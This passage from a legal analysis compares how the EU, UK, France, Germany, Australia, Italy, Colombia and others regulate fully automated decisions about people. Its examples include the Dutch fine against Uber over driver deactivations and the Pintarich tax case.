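In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended drivers temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or their customer ratings fell too low, and removed them permanently if the low ratings continued. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French data protection authority (CNIL), the decisions counted as automated because of the "complete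 absence of human intervention".

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the law does not forbid companies to score or deactivate drivers. Uber's main violation was doing so without human involvement, and the authority also found that it had told drivers too little about how the system worked. The main violation was the same whether a driver had committed fraud or the software had wrongly suspected them.

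Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews. If Uber can show that people reviewed the deactivations, the courts will have to decide whether those reviews were meaningful enough to count as human involvement.

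In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had looked at the software's findings, but the court thought their part had been little more than symbolic. EU data protection authorities had taken the same approach in 2017, when they advised that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Draft Dutch guidance from 2025 adds that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

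These standards rightly reject sign-off by someone who has not read the case, but that does not show that genuine review improves decisions. The evidence on reviewers in the previous section suggests that it often makes them worse. A company could comply with Article 22 by giving its staff real power to overrule accurate software, and end up wrongly suspending more drivers. Accepting that risk makes sense only if having a person decide is worth some extra errors, or if the reviewers also talk to the drivers and learn facts missing from the software's data.

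### Letting software go first

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the less restrictive Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The British rule thus moves human involvement from before the decision to after it, and only for people who ask.

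Some people will not ask for human intervention because they do not know they have a right to it. A Dutch survey described by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of this right. If claimants in the running case were equally unaware and the refusal letter did not tell them, more than 100 of the 320 people wrongly refused would not know they could ask. A plain sentence in the letter would inform most of them.

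The British reform would change less for the disability claimant than for an Uber driver, because automated decisions that use health data still need either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. For ordinary data, the new rule is close to the contestability view, except that it guarantees a human reviewer even if a second program would be better at reviewing the challenge.

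The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, Article 22 would become a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and a company could use software alone even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a company with enough staff to make the decisions may find it hard to argue that a contract makes automation "necessary".

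The member states' first draft apparently removed the proposed changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, welcomed the removal. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

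### Who controls the rules

France used the second exception in 2018 to let its agencies make more decisions by algorithm. A group of senators objected that agencies using self-learning programs would hand over their power to make rules. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council upheld the law because of its conditions:

- The agency must say that it used an algorithm and describe its main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
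- The person must be able to appeal, and the agency may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.
- An algorithm may not decide alone using sensitive data, which include health data.
- The agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person.

The Council concluded from the last condition that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

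The main concern here is control. Citron described American programmers who accidentally changed benefits policy. A program that rewrites its own rules could change policy without any programmer. An agency could prevent this by freezing the program and approving each new version, but it would still have to explain an individual's result in detail, which would be difficult with a large language model. In the running case, the third condition rules out the software's refusal and the second rules out the automated appeal, and a lower error rate would not change either conclusion.

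Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful results. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its judgement about whether a legal standard is met, as they do with some examination grades.

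If a Chicago principal "may" suspend a student for wearing an earring, the decision is discretionary, and software could not make it alone under a rule like Germany's. The rule is sensible if discretion means responding to reasons that nobody listed in advance. It is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because officials with discretion are also the most likely to treat similar people differently, and the German legislature made no exception for software that proves more consistent than those officials.

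Section 35a might not protect the disability claimant, though, because a vague term such as "disabled" does not by itself give an authority discretion. A court can decide for itself whether someone meets the definition. Germany has a separate provision for social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of its Social Code. It allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. For example, if a claimant writes that she was in hospital during her year without work, the authority must consider that.

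### A letter without a decision

In Australia, a court's insistence on a human decision hurt a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed the tax office both tax and interest. In December 2014, the tax office sent him a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stating that this included the interest. He paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed the interest because the letter had been a mistake. An official had entered details into a computer template and had not checked the letter it produced.

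In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The tax office's letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached, so the office had never decided to waive the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that letting an agency disown what it had told someone would be unfair. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

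*Pintarich* shows why it matters who can invoke a human-decision rule. Under Article 22, citizens can object that no person made the decision, but in *Pintarich* the government used the lack of a human decision to avoid being bound by its own letter. If courts applied the same reasoning to the silent refusal, the claimant might have no "decision" to appeal, even though she would still not receive the money.

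Australia avoids this result in some fields by statute. Its social security law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the decision of the department's head, so a refused claimant can seek review. This makes an official formally responsible for the decision, but does not ensure that anyone has considered the claim. In 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income figures to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government began consulting on one in November 2024.

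### Reserving judging to people

Italy's 2025 AI law (Law 132) is stricter about courts than any of these rules is about agencies. Article 15 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. It has no exception for consent, small claims or accurate software. Judges may still use AI for other work. Article 14 lets public agencies use AI to support decisions but leaves a person solely responsible for them.

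The law builds on a 2019 case in which the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, reviewed an algorithm that had assigned some teachers to posts far from where they had asked to work. The court accepted automation in principle but required a person in the process who could check, confirm or reject the result.

Colombia's Constitutional Court treated a judge's use of AI as a question of due process. A judge in Cartagena had ruled that a health insurer must exempt an autistic child from certain charges, and his judgment quoted an exchange with ChatGPT that agreed with him. In decision T-323 of 2024, the Court found no violation because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. The Court held that AI could assist a judge but could not replace the judge's reasoning. It ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, and that body did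 so in December 2024.

On this reasoning, if the judge had let the chatbot decide, the judgment would have been invalid even though the chatbot's answer was correct. But others cannot easily check whether he wrote his decision before asking the chatbot. A judge who asks first can produce the same document, and American courts, at least, seldom allow lawyers to question judges about how they decided.

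The EU's AI Act is less absolute. It classes AI that helps courts research facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. Such systems must be suitably accurate, and people must also be able to oversee and override them, so accuracy does not remove the need for oversight. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, fall outside the category. According to the preamble, final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble does not create a ban by itself. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

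China's Supreme People's Court told courts in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place. Chinese courts still use AI to draft judgments on a large scale, so the rule's effect depends on how carefully judges read the drafts. Brazil's court rules also forbid AI that predicts reoffending from personality traits, as Ferrari and colleagues explain. Like the *Loomis* ruling, this ban concerns the evidence a judge may use rather than who decides.

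Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* that a right to a human judge is implicit in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Europe's main association of bars has called for such a right at every stage of proceedings, and a United Nations expert on judicial independence has said that the existing right to a tribunal "requires access to a human judge". European courts have not yet had to decide whether Article 6 includes this right. Farooqui's argument that a machine cannot explain its decisions in accessible language has become much weaker, since current models do this easily. His argument from independence is stronger, because whoever trains or updates the program can influence every case it decides.

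### The reasons behind the rules

These laws protect different things, and the closest of the three views varies with them:

| Rule | Main reason | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Dignity, and fear that people will defer to machines | Human-decision, then contestability once an exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Correcting errors after the decision | Contestability |
| France, decision 2018-765 DC | Officials' control of the rules | Contestability, with a human decision on appeal |
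| Germany, section 35a | Discretion | Human-decision, where the authority has a choice |
| Australia, *Pintarich* | The legal meaning of "decision" | Human-decision, but in form only |
| Italy, Article 15, and Colombia, T-323 | The judge's responsibility and reasoning | Human-decision |

None of these rules follows the accuracy view, because an agency cannot excuse a breach by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff. That may be a defect in rules meant to correct errors. If the British safeguards exist mainly for that purpose, an agency with a better automated appeal could reasonably ask why it must still provide a person. Current accuracy matters less when the purpose of a rule is control, because a program that can change its own rules may become inaccurate.

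Dignity explains some exceptions to Article 22 better than others. Letting someone freely choose a quick automated answer respects her wishes, although Pasquale would still object to making such rights waivable. The exception for decisions authorised by statute is harder to explain, because a legislature's authorisation does not make a claimant feel heard when software refuses her.
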